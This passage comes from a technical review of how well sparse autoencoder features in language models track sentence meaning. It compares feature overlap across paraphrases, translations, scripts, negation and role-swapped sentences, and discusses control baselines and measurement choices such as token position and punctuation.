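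Recent models do much better when they process both sentences together, as in Deng's experiment, but in a feature-overlap test the model processes each sentence separately.

### Who did what to whom

Yu and Ettinger's pairs such as "law school" and "school law" tested word order in short phrases. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, applied the idea to whole sentences. They read the model's vector at the full stop, as Karne did, but used the whole vector instead of SAE features. (For BERT, they used a special token that serves the same purpose.) Their 94 sets of sentences follow this pattern:

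| Sentence | Relation to "The lawyer saved the author" |
|---|---|
| "The author was saved by the lawyer" | Same claim, passive |
| "The attorney rescued the writer" | Same claim, new words |
| "The author saved the lawyer" | Opposite roles, same words |

In BERT, GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Persimmon 8B, the sentence with opposite roles was closer to the original than either sentence that made the same claim. People rated the passive sentence as more similar to the original than the opposite-role sentence. If overlap between SAE features behaves like vector similarity, the features of all four models would fail a test that requires paraphrases to overlap with the original more than opposite-role sentences do.

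Information about roles could still be present in a small part of the vector. To check, Denning and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize whether two sentences had the same roles, using 12 grammatical structures and testing on structures the classifier had not seen. Accuracy was mostly below 0.6, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The attention patterns of one component in BERT gave an accuracy of 0.79, so at least one of these models computes the roles even though its vectors barely reflect them.

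These models are old or small, and newer ones give a more favorable result. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) used sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. Simple classifiers accurately identified the subject and the object from the vector at the full stop in Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B.

Zhang and McCoy also trained SAEs on these vectors and looked for features that represent a word in a particular role, such as "actor" as the subject. For ordinary SAEs on the three language models, such a feature was more active on a sentence with the word in that role than on one without it in 94% to 98% of comparisons. If "actor" has separate features as subject and as object, swapping the roles will change which features are active.

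But the subject always comes before the object in these sentences, so a feature for "actor" as the subject might instead respond to "actor" as the first noun. Telling the two apart would require passive sentences. The SAEs were also trained only on this type of sentence, so a general-purpose SAE may have no features for such specific combinations.

### One feature for "not"

Negation can reverse a claim with only a small change in wording. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) wrote 350 sentence pairs in each of English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. The sentences in each pair differ only in negation, such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight". They looked for SAE features that were more active on the negated sentences, and chose one each from Gemma-3-4B, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

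The chosen features largely separate negated sentences from affirmative ones in all four languages, although the Llama feature is less reliable in Vietnamese. Adding or subtracting the Gemma or Qwen feature's direction during translation reversed the sentence's meaning in at least 91% of cases in every language. These features track something about the claim, not just an English word.

A feature for negation would hardly affect Jaccard overlap. If a sentence activates 22 features and its negation activates the same 22 plus one for negation, the overlap is 22/23, or 0.96. That is far above the 0.63 that Karne found for English paraphrases, even though the two sentences make opposite claims and the SAE represents the difference. In practice, adding "not" would probably change other features as well.

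Reading features only at the last token could miss the difference entirely. The Gemma feature is strongly active at the word "not" or its equivalent, but may be inactive by the full stop. The Llama feature is also active on other tokens in a negated context, so it is more likely to still be active at the end.

Nguyen and colleagues selected these features using explicit negation, so we can't assume the features would distinguish "approve" from "reject". The pairs also don't include changed numbers or a change from "may" to "will", which can alter a claim just as seriously.

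### A ladder of partners

A search for studies that use near-miss pairs as a floor for SAE feature overlap found none. Such a test would be most informative with several partners for each sentence, from unrelated to nearly identical. For the sentence about the budget, they might be:

| Partner | Example | Word overlap | What a higher overlap for the paraphrase would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | "Her grandfather collected Roman coins." | 0 | Features respond to something the paraphrase keeps, possibly just its genre or topic |
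| Same genre | "Police reopened the coastal road on Sunday." | 0.15 | The style of news reports isn't the whole explanation |
| Same topic | "On Tuesday, the committee postponed the budget debate." | 0.50 | Topic and participants aren't the whole explanation |
| Near miss | "The committee voted to reject the budget on Tuesday." | 0.78 | The shared claim outweighs the extra shared words |

The same-topic partner is especially useful because it shares five words with the original, the same number as the true paraphrase. (Its word overlap is slightly higher, at 0.50 against 0.45, only because it is shorter.) If the paraphrase still has a higher feature overlap, neither topic nor the number of shared words is a likely reason. The paraphrase is also closer to the original in other ways, since both describe a vote and its outcome, so this result still wouldn't prove that features track the exact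 claim.

The near miss is too hard a test in this form because it shares many more words with the original than the paraphrase does. A fairer version would change the claim in the paraphrase: "On Tuesday, the committee rejected the budget by vote." This sentence also has a word overlap of 0.45 with the original, so the main remaining difference is whether the committee approved the budget. Counting word stems would still favor the true paraphrase a little, because "approved" and "approve" share a stem. Shuffling the words, as Verma and colleagues did, also keeps the vocabulary the same, but the result may not make a claim.

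The effect should be large enough to measure. An overlap of 0.63 corresponds to about 17.3 shared features out of 22.4. If rejecting the budget replaced one shared feature with another, the overlap would fall to about 0.57. If the differences between the two overlaps had a standard deviation of 0.1 across 300 sentences, the standard error of the mean difference would be about 0.006.

Researchers should also record which features change, because an average over the whole set might hide a single informative feature. A feature that is on for the original and the true paraphrase but off for the rejecting version may track the claim, especially if it behaves the same way for other approvals and rejections.

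Karne's validators already had a list of changes that would make suitable near misses, including a flipped negation, a different number or name, a reversed comparison, and a swapped subject and object. It would be best to report results for each kind separately, because an SAE could have an excellent feature for negation and none that distinguishes 30 deaths from 300. Wahle (2025) argues in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* that a yes-or-no judgment of whether two texts are paraphrases hides which linguistic changes preserve the meaning.

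## How do shared language and script distort the comparison?

Translation can avoid the problem of shared vocabulary because it keeps a sentence's claim while replacing nearly all of its words. In Russian, "The ferry was late because of fog" becomes "Паром опоздал из-за тумана", which shares no words with the English. A feature that is active for both sentences can't be responding to English vocabulary.

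Translating an English sentence changes its language and often its script, while paraphrasing it in English changes neither. Some features respond to a text's language regardless of its topic. Features for English are active for both sentences in any English pair, related or not, which raises the overlap. In an English–Russian pair, each language's features are active for only one sentence, which lowers the overlap. The amount of overlap we attribute to meaning therefore depends on whether the unrelated pairs combine the same languages and scripts as the related ones.

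### Features that respond to a language

*Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) scored SAE features by how specific each one is to a single language. In layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, the top four features for each language scored higher than a random feature. This test is fairly easy to pass, since the best four of many thousands of features should beat one chosen at random.

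Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) gives stronger evidence. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and studied its features with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. In the first few layers, some features at the final token indicate the language of the text. When the researchers replaced one language's features with another's, the model answered in the new language but still gave the opposite of "small". Many other features did not depend on the language. Of the 27 features in the groups the researchers considered multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts.

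To see how language features affect an overlap score, suppose every sentence activates 22 features: 5 that fire on almost any text, 3 for its language, 7 for its meaning and 7 for its particular words.

| Pair | Shared features | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase, same language | 5 + 3 + 7 = 15 | 15/29 = 0.517 |
| Unrelated, same language | 5 + 3 = 8 | 8/36 = 0.222 |
| Translation | 5 + 7 = 12 | 12/32 = 0.375 |
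| Unrelated, different languages | 5 | 5/39 = 0.128 |

Meaning contributes the same seven features to the paraphrase and the translation. Its effect appears to be 0.153 if we subtract the same-language floor from the translation, but 0.389 if we subtract the cross-language floor from the paraphrase. These features can therefore look more than twice as important in one comparison as in the other.

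Matching the floors removes most of this discrepancy. With matched floors, the difference is still larger for the paraphrase (0.295) than for the translation (0.247), because the same seven features change the Jaccard score by different amounts depending on the rest of the overlap. By contrast, the share of each sentence's features that the other sentence also activates rises by 7/22, or 32 percentage points, in both cases.

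### Three floors for unrelated sentences

In the March study, Karne found that the overlap between unrelated sentences averaged 0.31 when both were in Serbian and in the same script, 0.28 when both were in Serbian but in different scripts, and 0.19 when one was in Serbian and the other in English. Model size had a large effect that these averages don't show, as this table does (each figure is a mean over the two Serbian scripts).

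| Unrelated pair | 270M | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian, same script | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Serbian, different scripts | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Serbian and English | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

In the smallest model, sharing a script adds about 0.06 to the overlap between unrelated Serbian sentences, and sharing a language adds another 0.17. In the largest model, script adds almost nothing and language adds 0.05. Using unrelated-sentence controls with the same language and script as the paraphrases therefore matters most for small models, where language and script features seem to make up a larger share of the active features.

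Script also matters very little once the languages differ. Serbian in Latin letters overlaps with unrelated English sentences by 0.193 on average, and Serbian in Cyrillic by 0.185. If features for the Latin alphabet were common at the ends of sentences, we would expect a larger gap.

Not all of the drop from 0.28 to 0.19 has to come from features for Serbian. Unrelated English sentences overlap by only 0.25, less than unrelated Serbian ones, so English sentences may simply activate fewer common features. The formula for expected overlap limits how much this can explain. When each feature's firing rate is pᵢ in Serbian and qᵢ in English, the expected number of shared features satisfies

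p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … ≤ √[(p₁² + p₂² + …) × (q₁² + q₂² + …)]

Two unrelated Serbian sentences share about 47% of their active features, and two unrelated English sentences share 40%. If the active sets are all of similar size, a Serbian sentence and an unrelated English one could share at most √(0.47 × 0.40), or about 43%. They would reach that limit only if the same features were common in both languages, in the same proportions. They actually share about 32%, so some of the common features must fire much more often in one language than in the other.

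The choice of floor can change a conclusion. The same sentence in Latin and Cyrillic has an overlap of 0.50 in the smallest model and 0.65 in the largest. Subtracting each of the three floors gives these results:

| Floor subtracted | 270M | 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian, same script | 0.02 | 0.44 |
| Serbian, different scripts | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| Serbian and English | 0.25 | 0.49 |

The middle row gives the right floor because its unrelated pairs also cross from one script to the other. The smallest model appears to match sentences across scripts fairly well when measured against the English floor, but about two-thirds of that apparent ability disappears with the cross-script floor. The effect also grows about fivefold from the smallest model to the largest with the cross-script floor, but only doubles with the English one.

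A floor that is too high can hide a real effect. Suppose a Serbian sentence and its English translation had an overlap of 0.40 in the smallest model. That would be 0.15 above the floor for unrelated Serbian and English sentences, but 0.08 below the floor for two unrelated Serbian sentences. A researcher who used the Serbian floor might conclude that the features did not track meaning across languages.

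### Paragraphs in English, French and Chinese

Anthropic's researchers used a separate baseline for each pair of languages. They collected paragraphs on a wide range of topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. They recorded every feature that was active anywhere in each version of a paragraph, then calculated the Jaccard overlap between two language versions at each layer. For English–Chinese translations, for example, the baseline was the overlap between unrelated English and Chinese paragraphs.

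Features in the first and last layers were highly specific to one language, while those in the middle layers were shared more widely across languages. The usual explanation is that the early layers convert tokens into concepts and the late layers convert concepts back into tokens, and both steps depend on the language.

The researchers also ran the test on a smaller model and found that Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features between languages, especially for English–Chinese and French–Chinese. These pairs don't share a script, so similar spellings can't explain the gain. Shared spellings could help more with English and French, which have thousands of nearly identical words. The result agrees with Karne's finding that larger Gemma models share more features across the two Serbian scripts. As in that study, though, part of the difference could come from the tools, because each model has its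 own learned features.

Six months later, Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) reported in *Circuits Updates* that the overlap between translations in this test increases with text length. They considered two explanations. Features unrelated to meaning, such as those for position in the text, might be inflating the score, or the model might understand the text more fully as it reads, so that later parts of the two texts activate more of the same features.

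To find out, Jermyn and Gurnee compared only the first sentences of paired English and French paragraphs, then only the last sentences. Sentence length does not change systematically within a paragraph, so under the first explanation, overlap should be similar at both ends. The last sentences usually overlapped more. In the baseline of unrelated sentences, the first sentences overlapped more than the last ones. Both results support the second explanation, although Jermyn and Gurnee present them as preliminary.

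The floor therefore depends on position in a text as well as on language. A single floor averaged over whole paragraphs would be too low for the first sentences and too high for the last, making the growth in shared meaning look smaller than it is. Tests on isolated sentences, including both of Karne's, measure only what the model represents at the start of a text.

### Changing one property at a time

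Karne designed the June study to separate the effects of script, wording, language and meaning. Four comparisons on the same 300 sentences gave these average overlaps across all 62 layers of Gemma-3-27B:

| What changes | Pair | Overlap | What the floor pair shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian sentence in Cyrillic and in Latin | 0.73 | Script only |
| Wording | English sentence and English paraphrase | 0.63 | No floor; compared with 1.0 |
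| Language | Serbian and Russian versions, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 | Language only |
| All three | English sentence and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | None of the four properties |

Changing the script disturbs the features least, rewording disturbs them more, and changing the language disturbs them most. Karne found the same general pattern in Gemma-3-1B and Gemma-3-12B, including higher overlap across scripts than across languages.

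Only the last comparison, between an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, has a floor that isolates one property. The paraphrase and the unrelated Russian sentence used for the floor both differ from the English sentence in script, language and wording. The only systematic difference between the two Russian sentences is that the paraphrase keeps the original's content. That content includes the topic, but no effect of language or script can explain why the paraphrase's 0.39 is higher than the floor of 0.13.

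In the script comparison, the main pair is a Serbian sentence written in Cyrillic and in Latin script. The floor pair is the Cyrillic version and an unrelated Russian sentence, also in Cyrillic. The main pair shares language, wording and meaning, while the floor pair shares only script. Subtracting the floor pair's feature overlap from the main pair's therefore gives the combined effect of language, wording and meaning, minus the effect of script. The result shows that two texts can share more features by being the same sentence than by being in the same alphabet, but it doesn't measure the effect of script.

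The language comparison has the same problem. Its main pair is the same sentence in Serbian and Russian, both written in Cyrillic. Its floor pair is the Serbian sentence in Cyrillic and an unrelated Serbian sentence in Latin script, which share only their language.

Swapping the two floors would fix both comparisons without new data. The right floor for the same Serbian sentence in two scripts is the overlap between unrelated Serbian sentences, one in Cyrillic and one in Latin. The right floor for a translation between Serbian and Russian is the overlap between unrelated sentences in those languages, both in Cyrillic. The swap probably wouldn't overturn the finding that most features survive a change of script, since the matched floor for Gemma-3-27B in the March study was only 0.21, although that study used wider SAEs.

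The overlap of 0.50 between Serbian and Russian may also be higher than for most pairs of languages. Both are Slavic, and some words are identical, such as "вода" (water) and "на" (on). *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) compared 15 languages in Llama 3.2 1B and found that closely related languages tend to share more of their language-associated features. Comparing English with Chinese would probably show a larger effect of language, but those languages also differ in script.

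Adding up the separate effects of script, wording and language greatly overstates their combined effect. Changing the script removes about 16% of shared features, rewording removes 23%, and changing the language removes 33%. If these losses were additive, an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase would share only 28% of their features, not much more than the 23% shared by unrelated sentences. They actually share 56%. The losses overlap, because a feature lost when the language changes can't be lost again when the script changes, and a translation already replaces the words.

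The effects also vary with depth. Overlap across scripts stays high through most of the model and falls sharply near the output. Overlap between Serbian and Russian is high in the early layers and declines through the second half. That high early overlap seems to contradict Anthropic's result that early features are highly specific to a language. The likely reason is that Karne read the features at the final token, usually a full stop, which is the same in both languages. In the first few layers, the vector there may represent little besides the full stop. Anthropic counted features that were active anywhere in the text, so the different words of each language affected the count even in the early layers.

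### Digits and names in two languages

The names and numbers that a paraphrase keeps can raise the overlap even after we subtract the floor, and some of them also stay the same in translation. One of the Karne sentences describes 34 overheating incidents reported by Apple, and "34" looks the same in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. So do codes such as "H5N1".

Shared tokens can bring a model's representations of two languages closer together even when the tokens mean different things in each language. In *False Friends Are Not Foes*, Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) trained 24 small models, four for each of six pairs of English and another language. Within each pair, the languages shared all their common tokens in one model, only those with similar meanings in another, only those with different meanings (such as "pie", a dish in English and a foot in Spanish) in a third,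 and none in the fourth.

They then compared each token's average vector in one language with its average vector in the other, using random pairs of tokens as a floor. When the languages shared only tokens with different meanings, those tokens were more similar than tokens that meant the same thing but weren't shared. The difference was 1.0 to 1.6 standard deviations for English paired with Turkish, Chinese, Arabic or Swahili. It was not significant for Spanish or German, perhaps because the surrounding text helped the models more.

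The models whose two languages shared no tokens provide better evidence that representations track meaning. In these models, tokens with similar meanings still had more similar vectors than tokens with different meanings, by 0.5 to 1.0 standard deviations. A model can evidently connect two languages to some extent without any common vocabulary, although shared tokens help a great deal.

These models are much smaller than Gemma-3-27B, and Kallini and colleagues compared vectors for individual tokens, where shared spelling should matter most. Shared spelling probably has less effect at the end of a sentence. A direct check would pair each original sentence with an unrelated Russian sentence that contains the same numbers and names. A simpler check would recalculate the overlap using only sentences without digits, names or abbreviations.

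### Does the number of tokens explain the difference?

The number of tokens per word also varies by language and script. Gemma's tokenizer uses an average of 1.24 tokens per word for the original English sentences in the June study, 1.88 for Russian, 1.98 for Serbian Latin and 2.26 for Serbian Cyrillic. A sentence that takes 26 tokens in English takes about 45 in Serbian Cyrillic. Features that track position in a text could respond to these differences, and a word split into many pieces may be harder for the model to recognize.

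Karne compared token counts for the 300 Serbian sentences in both scripts. The Cyrillic version averaged 5.4 more tokens than the Latin one, with differences ranging from 3 fewer to 19 more. Sentences with a larger difference tended to have slightly lower overlap between scripts (r = −0.17), and the token difference accounted for about 3% of the variation in overlap. The token difference had no detectable relationship with the number of active features.

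The correlation is weak but probably real, since it would arise by chance only about 0.3% of the time. The shorter sentences in the March study showed almost no correlation.

A correlation across sentences can't by itself show how much the average gap of 5.4 tokens lowers the average overlap, but we can estimate this if we assume how much overlap varies. The token difference had a standard deviation of 3.6. If the overlap had a standard deviation of 0.1, each extra token would lower it by 0.17 × 0.1/3.6, or about 0.005, and removing the whole gap would raise the average from 0.73 to about 0.76. Assuming the relationship is roughly linear, most of the loss between scripts must come from something other than the number of tokens.

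Karne's check covers only the number of tokens, so it doesn't rule out every effect of tokenization. Two versions of a word can have the same number of tokens but share none of them, and one set may be much more common in the model's training data than the other.

### Why romanized text gives a different answer

*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* seems to contradict Karne's result for script. Verma and colleagues converted text in languages such as Hindi, Russian and Chinese into Latin letters and checked whether the romanized text activated the same units (individual neurons or SAE features) as the original. The overlap between native and romanized text was typically below 0.3, and overlap between romanized text and English was close to zero. For Hindi, even removing the accents and other marks from the romanized text activated a largely different set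 of units.

They did not compare the active sets of two sentences. They first selected units associated with a language, using a measure called language activation probability entropy. For each unit, they calculated how often it was active in each language and converted these rates into shares p₁, p₂ and so on, which add up to 1. The entropy is then

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Verma and colleagues selected units with low entropy across the 11 languages in the romanization experiment, repeated the selection with romanized text, and compared the two lists. A unit that fires only on Hindi has an entropy of 0, while one that fires equally often on all 11 languages has an entropy of log 11, or about 2.4.

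SAE features also had to be active in at least 98% of the texts and on at least 10% of the tokens in some language. These rules exclude nearly every feature for particular content. A feature for elections could work perfectly in both scripts and still be excluded, because most texts aren't about elections. The rules keep features that raise the baseline similarity in a paraphrase test and remove almost all of those that distinguish a paraphrase from an unrelated sentence.

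Both results could therefore be correct. With 22.4 active features per sentence, an overlap of 0.73 means that about 19 are the same in both scripts and 3 or 4 in each script are different. If those 3 or 4 are active only in that script, Karne would find an overlap of about 0.73, and a study of only those features would find no overlap.

Selecting features by a cutoff can also make two lists look more different than the features are. A feature active in 99% of native-script texts and 97% of romanized ones would be on only the first list if the cutoff fell between those values, although its behavior had hardly changed. Whether a neuron counts as specific to one language also depends on the other languages in the comparison. Verma and colleagues found neurons that counted as English in the native-script run but not in the romanized one, even though romanization leaves English text unchanged.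 The likely cause is that a neuron that responds to Latin letters no longer looks specific to English once Hindi, Russian and Chinese are also written in Latin letters.

The other possible explanation is Karne's point that automatically romanized text is rare in models' training data. Hindi speakers often write in Latin letters, but with informal spellings rather than the systematic ones a transliteration program produces. An unfamiliar spelling might activate different features because it is unfamiliar, whatever its alphabet.

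Verma and colleagues partly address this. Their larger models, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, could translate romanized text reasonably well, but the lists of units still had little overlap, so a failure to understand the text doesn't fully explain the result. However, a model may understand an unusual spelling and still have features that mark it as unusual.

The two studies differ in both respects at once, so they can't show which explanation matters more.

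| Features compared | Automatic romanization | Two scripts in everyday use |
|---|---|---|
| Only those associated with a language | Typically below 0.3 | Unknown |
| The whole active set | Unknown | 0.73 |

The empty cells would be fairly easy to fill. Applying the entropy method to Serbian would show whether language-associated features remain separate when both scripts are familiar. Comparing the full sets of active features for native and automatically romanized Hindi would show whether most features stay active when the spelling is unfamiliar. Ideally, one study would fill all four cells with the same model, because models differ too. Karne's overlap between Serbian scripts was only 0.48 in Llama-3.1-8B, with a different kind of SAE.

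Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) give some indirect evidence in *The Latin Substrate*. They studied whole activity vectors in four models, using Hindi and Arabic in their native scripts and in the Latin forms that people actually write. In one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, a simple classifier could barely distinguish the scripts in the early layers but did so almost perfectly in the later ones. This fits the sharp late drop in overlap that Karne found for Serbian.

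Gurgurov and colleagues subtracted the average vector for text in native script from the average for text in Latin script at each layer. Adding the difference to the model's activations could switch its answer from Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi, to Latin letters while largely preserving the meaning. Script can therefore be a fairly small and separate part of what the model represents, as we would expect if the model had a few script features and many features shared across scripts. They did not measure SAE overlap, so their result makes this account more plausible but doesn't establish it.

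### Shuffled words and disabled neurons

Verma and colleagues also shuffled the words within each sentence and repeated the selection, which changed the lists of units much less than romanization had. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Chinese, Japanese and Thai, the overlap often exceeded 0.7. SAE features were less stable for several languages that use the Latin alphabet. Verma and colleagues conclude that the units mainly reflect words and letters, not grammar.

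This conclusion about language-associated units is reasonable, but the method makes it likely in advance. A feature has to be active in almost every text of a language to qualify, and shuffling leaves every word and letter in the text. Features for who did what to whom, which should be sensitive to word order, would rarely qualify. The result therefore doesn't mean that the model's other features ignore word order.

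To test whether the model uses these units, the researchers changed the activity of selected neurons and measured the effect on perplexity. The table gives the new perplexity as a multiple of the original, so values above 1 mean worse predictions. Changing the same number of randomly chosen neurons gave values between 0.95 and 1.06.

| Neurons changed | English, Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi, Llama-3.2-1B | English, Llama-3-8B | Hindi, Llama-3-8B |
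|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected with normal and shuffled text, set to zero | 1.12 | 2.79 | 0.93 | 4.35 |
| Selected only with normal text, set to zero | 0.96 | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Selected in native and romanized runs, replaced | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 1.06 |
| Selected only in the native run, replaced | 1.50 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 7.74 |

In the last two rows, the researchers replaced each neuron's activity with its average in the other language. The smaller model often switched to English, which is easier for it to predict, so the value of 0.31 doesn't mean that it became better at Hindi. Setting the neurons in the first row to zero damaged Hindi text, and the output mixed Devanagari and Latin letters inside single words.

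Verma and colleagues conclude that the neurons a model needs most are those that stay the same when the surface of a text changes. The Hindi results for word order support this, but in the larger model, disabling the same kind of neuron slightly improved predictions for English. The pattern is reversed for script, where giving neurons selected in both runs their values from the other language had little effect, but doing the same to neurons selected only in the native run had large effects. The model may still need the shared neurons, and the effect may be small because they do much the same job in Hindi and English.

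Script-specific neurons can therefore strongly influence what a model writes. If the same is true of SAE features, the three or four features that differ between Serbian scripts could matter more than their small effect on Jaccard overlap suggests.

### Can we remove the language features?

If a few features respond to language or script, researchers could use the entropy method to identify them and delete them before comparing two texts. The remaining overlap would depend less on which languages were involved, but only if the SAE has captured the model's information about language in separate features.

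Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, found that this isn't always the case. They took passages that Gemma-3-4B translated well in one direction and badly in another, and copied the model's vector at the last token of the successful prompt into the unsuccessful one, one layer at a time. For comparison, they copied the vector from a successful prompt about a different passage. Like an unrelated pair in an overlap test, this keeps the languages but changes the content.

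When the successful prompt asked for English, copying its vector at layer 16 of 34 usually switched the output to English. Whether the vector came from the same passage or a different one made no measurable difference, so the effect at that layer came from the language and not the content. Content started to matter one layer later. In a separate reading test with four possible answers, copying the vector for the same passage gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. With a vector from a different passage, accuracy stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing.

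Qian and Scherrer then looked for the switch to English in the SAE features. A single direction in the model's activity could produce the switch, but no set of SAE features could. In later layers, they found features that clearly distinguished related target languages, but changing them at the last token did not change the output language. Their prompts ended with the name of a target language and a colon, so the model may represent language differently at the end of an ordinary sentence. Even so, deleting every feature that looks language-specific may leave some information about language, so the comparison still needs a floor matched for language and script.

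## Which measurement choices change the answer?

In both of his 2026 studies, Karne compared English sentences with English paraphrases in Gemma-3-27B. The average overlap was 0.48 in March and 0.63 in June. The June sentences were longer (about 21 words on average, compared with 7 to 13 in March), but most of the other settings also changed. The June SAEs had a quarter as many features, with fewer active at once, and Karne read them at all 62 layers instead of three or four. We can't tell from the two averages which of these changes mattered.

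### Which token to read

In the June study, Karne compared three ways of getting one active set from a whole text: reading the last token, averaging over tokens and taking the maximum. With the maximum, overlap was near 1 and no longer cleanly separated related sentences from unrelated ones. With averaging, the results varied erratically from layer to layer. The four comparisons still ranked in the same order as with the last token (script highest, then wording, language and all three together), but the effect sizes differed.

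Taking the maximum across tokens gives every feature many chances to fire, so it should raise the overlap for both paraphrases and unrelated sentences. This alone probably wouldn't push the overlap between unrelated sentences close to 1, because they would still activate features for different words. Perhaps Karne combined the model's vectors before running the SAE. In many language models, the first token's vector contains a few enormous values, which could then dominate the maximum in every text.

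The maximum can work well if only the strongest features count. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), a language model read descriptions of a text's features and tried to pick out that text from ten. It succeeded 95.0% of the time with features chosen by their maximum, because these tend to be rare and tied to specific words. In a paraphrase test, the maximum would therefore give extra weight to names and other rare words that the paraphrase keeps. Features from an SAE trained on averages over whole conversational turns gave the more complete description in 79.7% of direct comparisons.

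The usual argument for the last token is that it is the only position where the model can draw on the entire text. *Follow the Features* (2026) gives this reason for using the last token to choose training examples for a chatbot. On one benchmark, though, this scored only slightly higher than averaging, at 2.24% compared with 1.96%.

In June, Karne chose the last token because it separated related from unrelated sentences most clearly. Choosing a method because it gives the largest gap between the two, and then reporting that gap, can exaggerate the result. It would be safer to choose the method on half of the sentences and measure the gap on the other half.

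### When every sentence ends in a full stop

Karne doesn't discuss final punctuation, but nearly all the sentences printed in the June paper end in a full stop. If most of the unprinted sentences do too, features that respond to the full stop probably raise every overlap, though we can only estimate by how much.

An English sentence shares about 12.6 of its 22.4 active features with its Russian paraphrase and 5.2 with an unrelated Russian sentence. Suppose three of the shared features in each pair respond only to the full stop. Without them, overlap would fall from 0.39 to 0.33 for the paraphrase and from 0.13 to 0.06 for the unrelated sentence, but the gap between the two would barely change, from 0.26 to 0.27. The full stop would make unrelated sentences look much more alike, but it would not produce the gap that is the evidence for shared meaning.

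Karne's finding that the overlap between English sentences and their Russian paraphrases drops over the first layer or two, then climbs to its peak, fits this account. The shared full stop could explain the high starting point. If it does, the floor measured with unrelated sentences should also start high.

The gap between paraphrases and unrelated sentences is less reliable when sentences end differently. One of Karne's examples ends with the word "non-serious" in quotation marks, so its last token probably includes a closing quotation mark. An English paraphrase would probably keep this ending, but most unrelated sentences wouldn't have it, so shared punctuation would be mistaken for shared meaning. Researchers could avoid this by comparing only pairs with the same final token. Deleting the full stops would be worse, because the overlap would then depend on whether a paraphrase ended with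 the same word as the original.

### Longer texts

In Jermyn and Gurnee's comparison, translated sentences overlapped more at the end of a paragraph than at the beginning, while unrelated sentences overlapped less, so the gap between them widened. Both results favor the explanation that the model represents the content more fully as it processes more text over the explanation that longer texts collect more accidental overlap.

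The result for translations is the stronger of the two. Unrelated paragraphs usually differ in length, so their last sentences start at different positions, while their first sentences all start at the same one. Features that track position could therefore explain why unrelated last sentences overlap less than unrelated first ones, but not why translated last sentences overlap more than translated first ones.

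The finding is very preliminary. It comes from a monthly update by Anthropic's interpretability team, which asks readers to treat these updates like a colleague's brief remarks at a lab meeting. Jermyn and Gurnee tested only one pair of languages, and they show how the differences are distributed but don't report an average gap or a confidence interval.

Karne matched the lengths of paraphrases and unrelated partners fairly closely, so length is unlikely to have created the gap, though it could still affect the gap's size. If the pattern holds for paraphrases, the same 300 sentences would show a larger gap at the end of a paragraph than they do alone.

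### Text around the sentence

Irrelevant text can have the opposite effect. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, made small changes to 1,000 short English texts and recorded which features changed in 27 SAEs from eight models. They read the features at the last token of a phrase that every version kept, so the token stayed the same.

One of the texts was "Maya bought two tickets for the jazz concert at the downtown theater." The table gives an example of each change to this sentence, with the average Jaccard overlap between original and changed texts across the whole study.

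| Change | Example | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant sentence in front | "The office window was closed before lunch." | 0.38 |
| Distracting instruction in front | "Ignore the unrelated note that the answer may involve bicycles." | 0.36 |
| Request about the text in front | "Restate and answer this same request:" | 0.39 |
| Format label in front | "Prompt:" | 0.38 |
| Extra punctuation | A comma after "tickets" | 0.69 |
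| Different word | "Olivia" instead of "Maya" | 0.78 |

Adding a label such as "Prompt:" before the sentence disturbed the features far more than replacing a word did, even though the label doesn't change what the sentence claims and replacing Maya with Olivia does. From the overlaps alone, one might conclude that the features track formatting more than meaning.

But the edits differ in size as well as kind. Added text gives the model something new to use at every later token, and an extra sentence also adds meaning. When Mei and Ma blocked Pythia, the smallest of the eight models, from using the added text, its response to irrelevant sentences fell to 5.5% of its original size, and its response to distracting instructions fell to 9.6%. Most of the change in Pythia therefore came from the added text itself, not from the shift in position.

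Mei and Ma also measured the size of feature changes, counting only features that changed in a consistent direction across several versions of an edit. Added context and format wrappers had a larger average effect than small local edits. This was true in all 27 SAEs and, when the effects were averaged over the SAEs, for all 1,000 texts.

A paraphrase test should present every sentence with the same surrounding text. If the originals appeared alone and the paraphrases appeared inside a chat format, the feature overlap between them would probably fall. The floor, which is the overlap between unrelated sentences, would probably fall less because those sentences share fewer features to begin with, so the gap between the two would shrink. Putting the same text around every sentence would avoid the mismatch but might raise the floor, since that text could activate its own features every time.

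### Thresholds, width and sparsity

In Karne's layer 31 SAE, 11.6% of active features were within 10% of their thresholds, or about 2.6 of the 22.4 features active for a text. An English paraphrase loses only about 5.1 of the original's features. At most, if all 2.6 were among those lost, half of the apparent loss would be features that had barely been active. In that case, leaving them out would raise the overlap from 0.63 to about 0.78.

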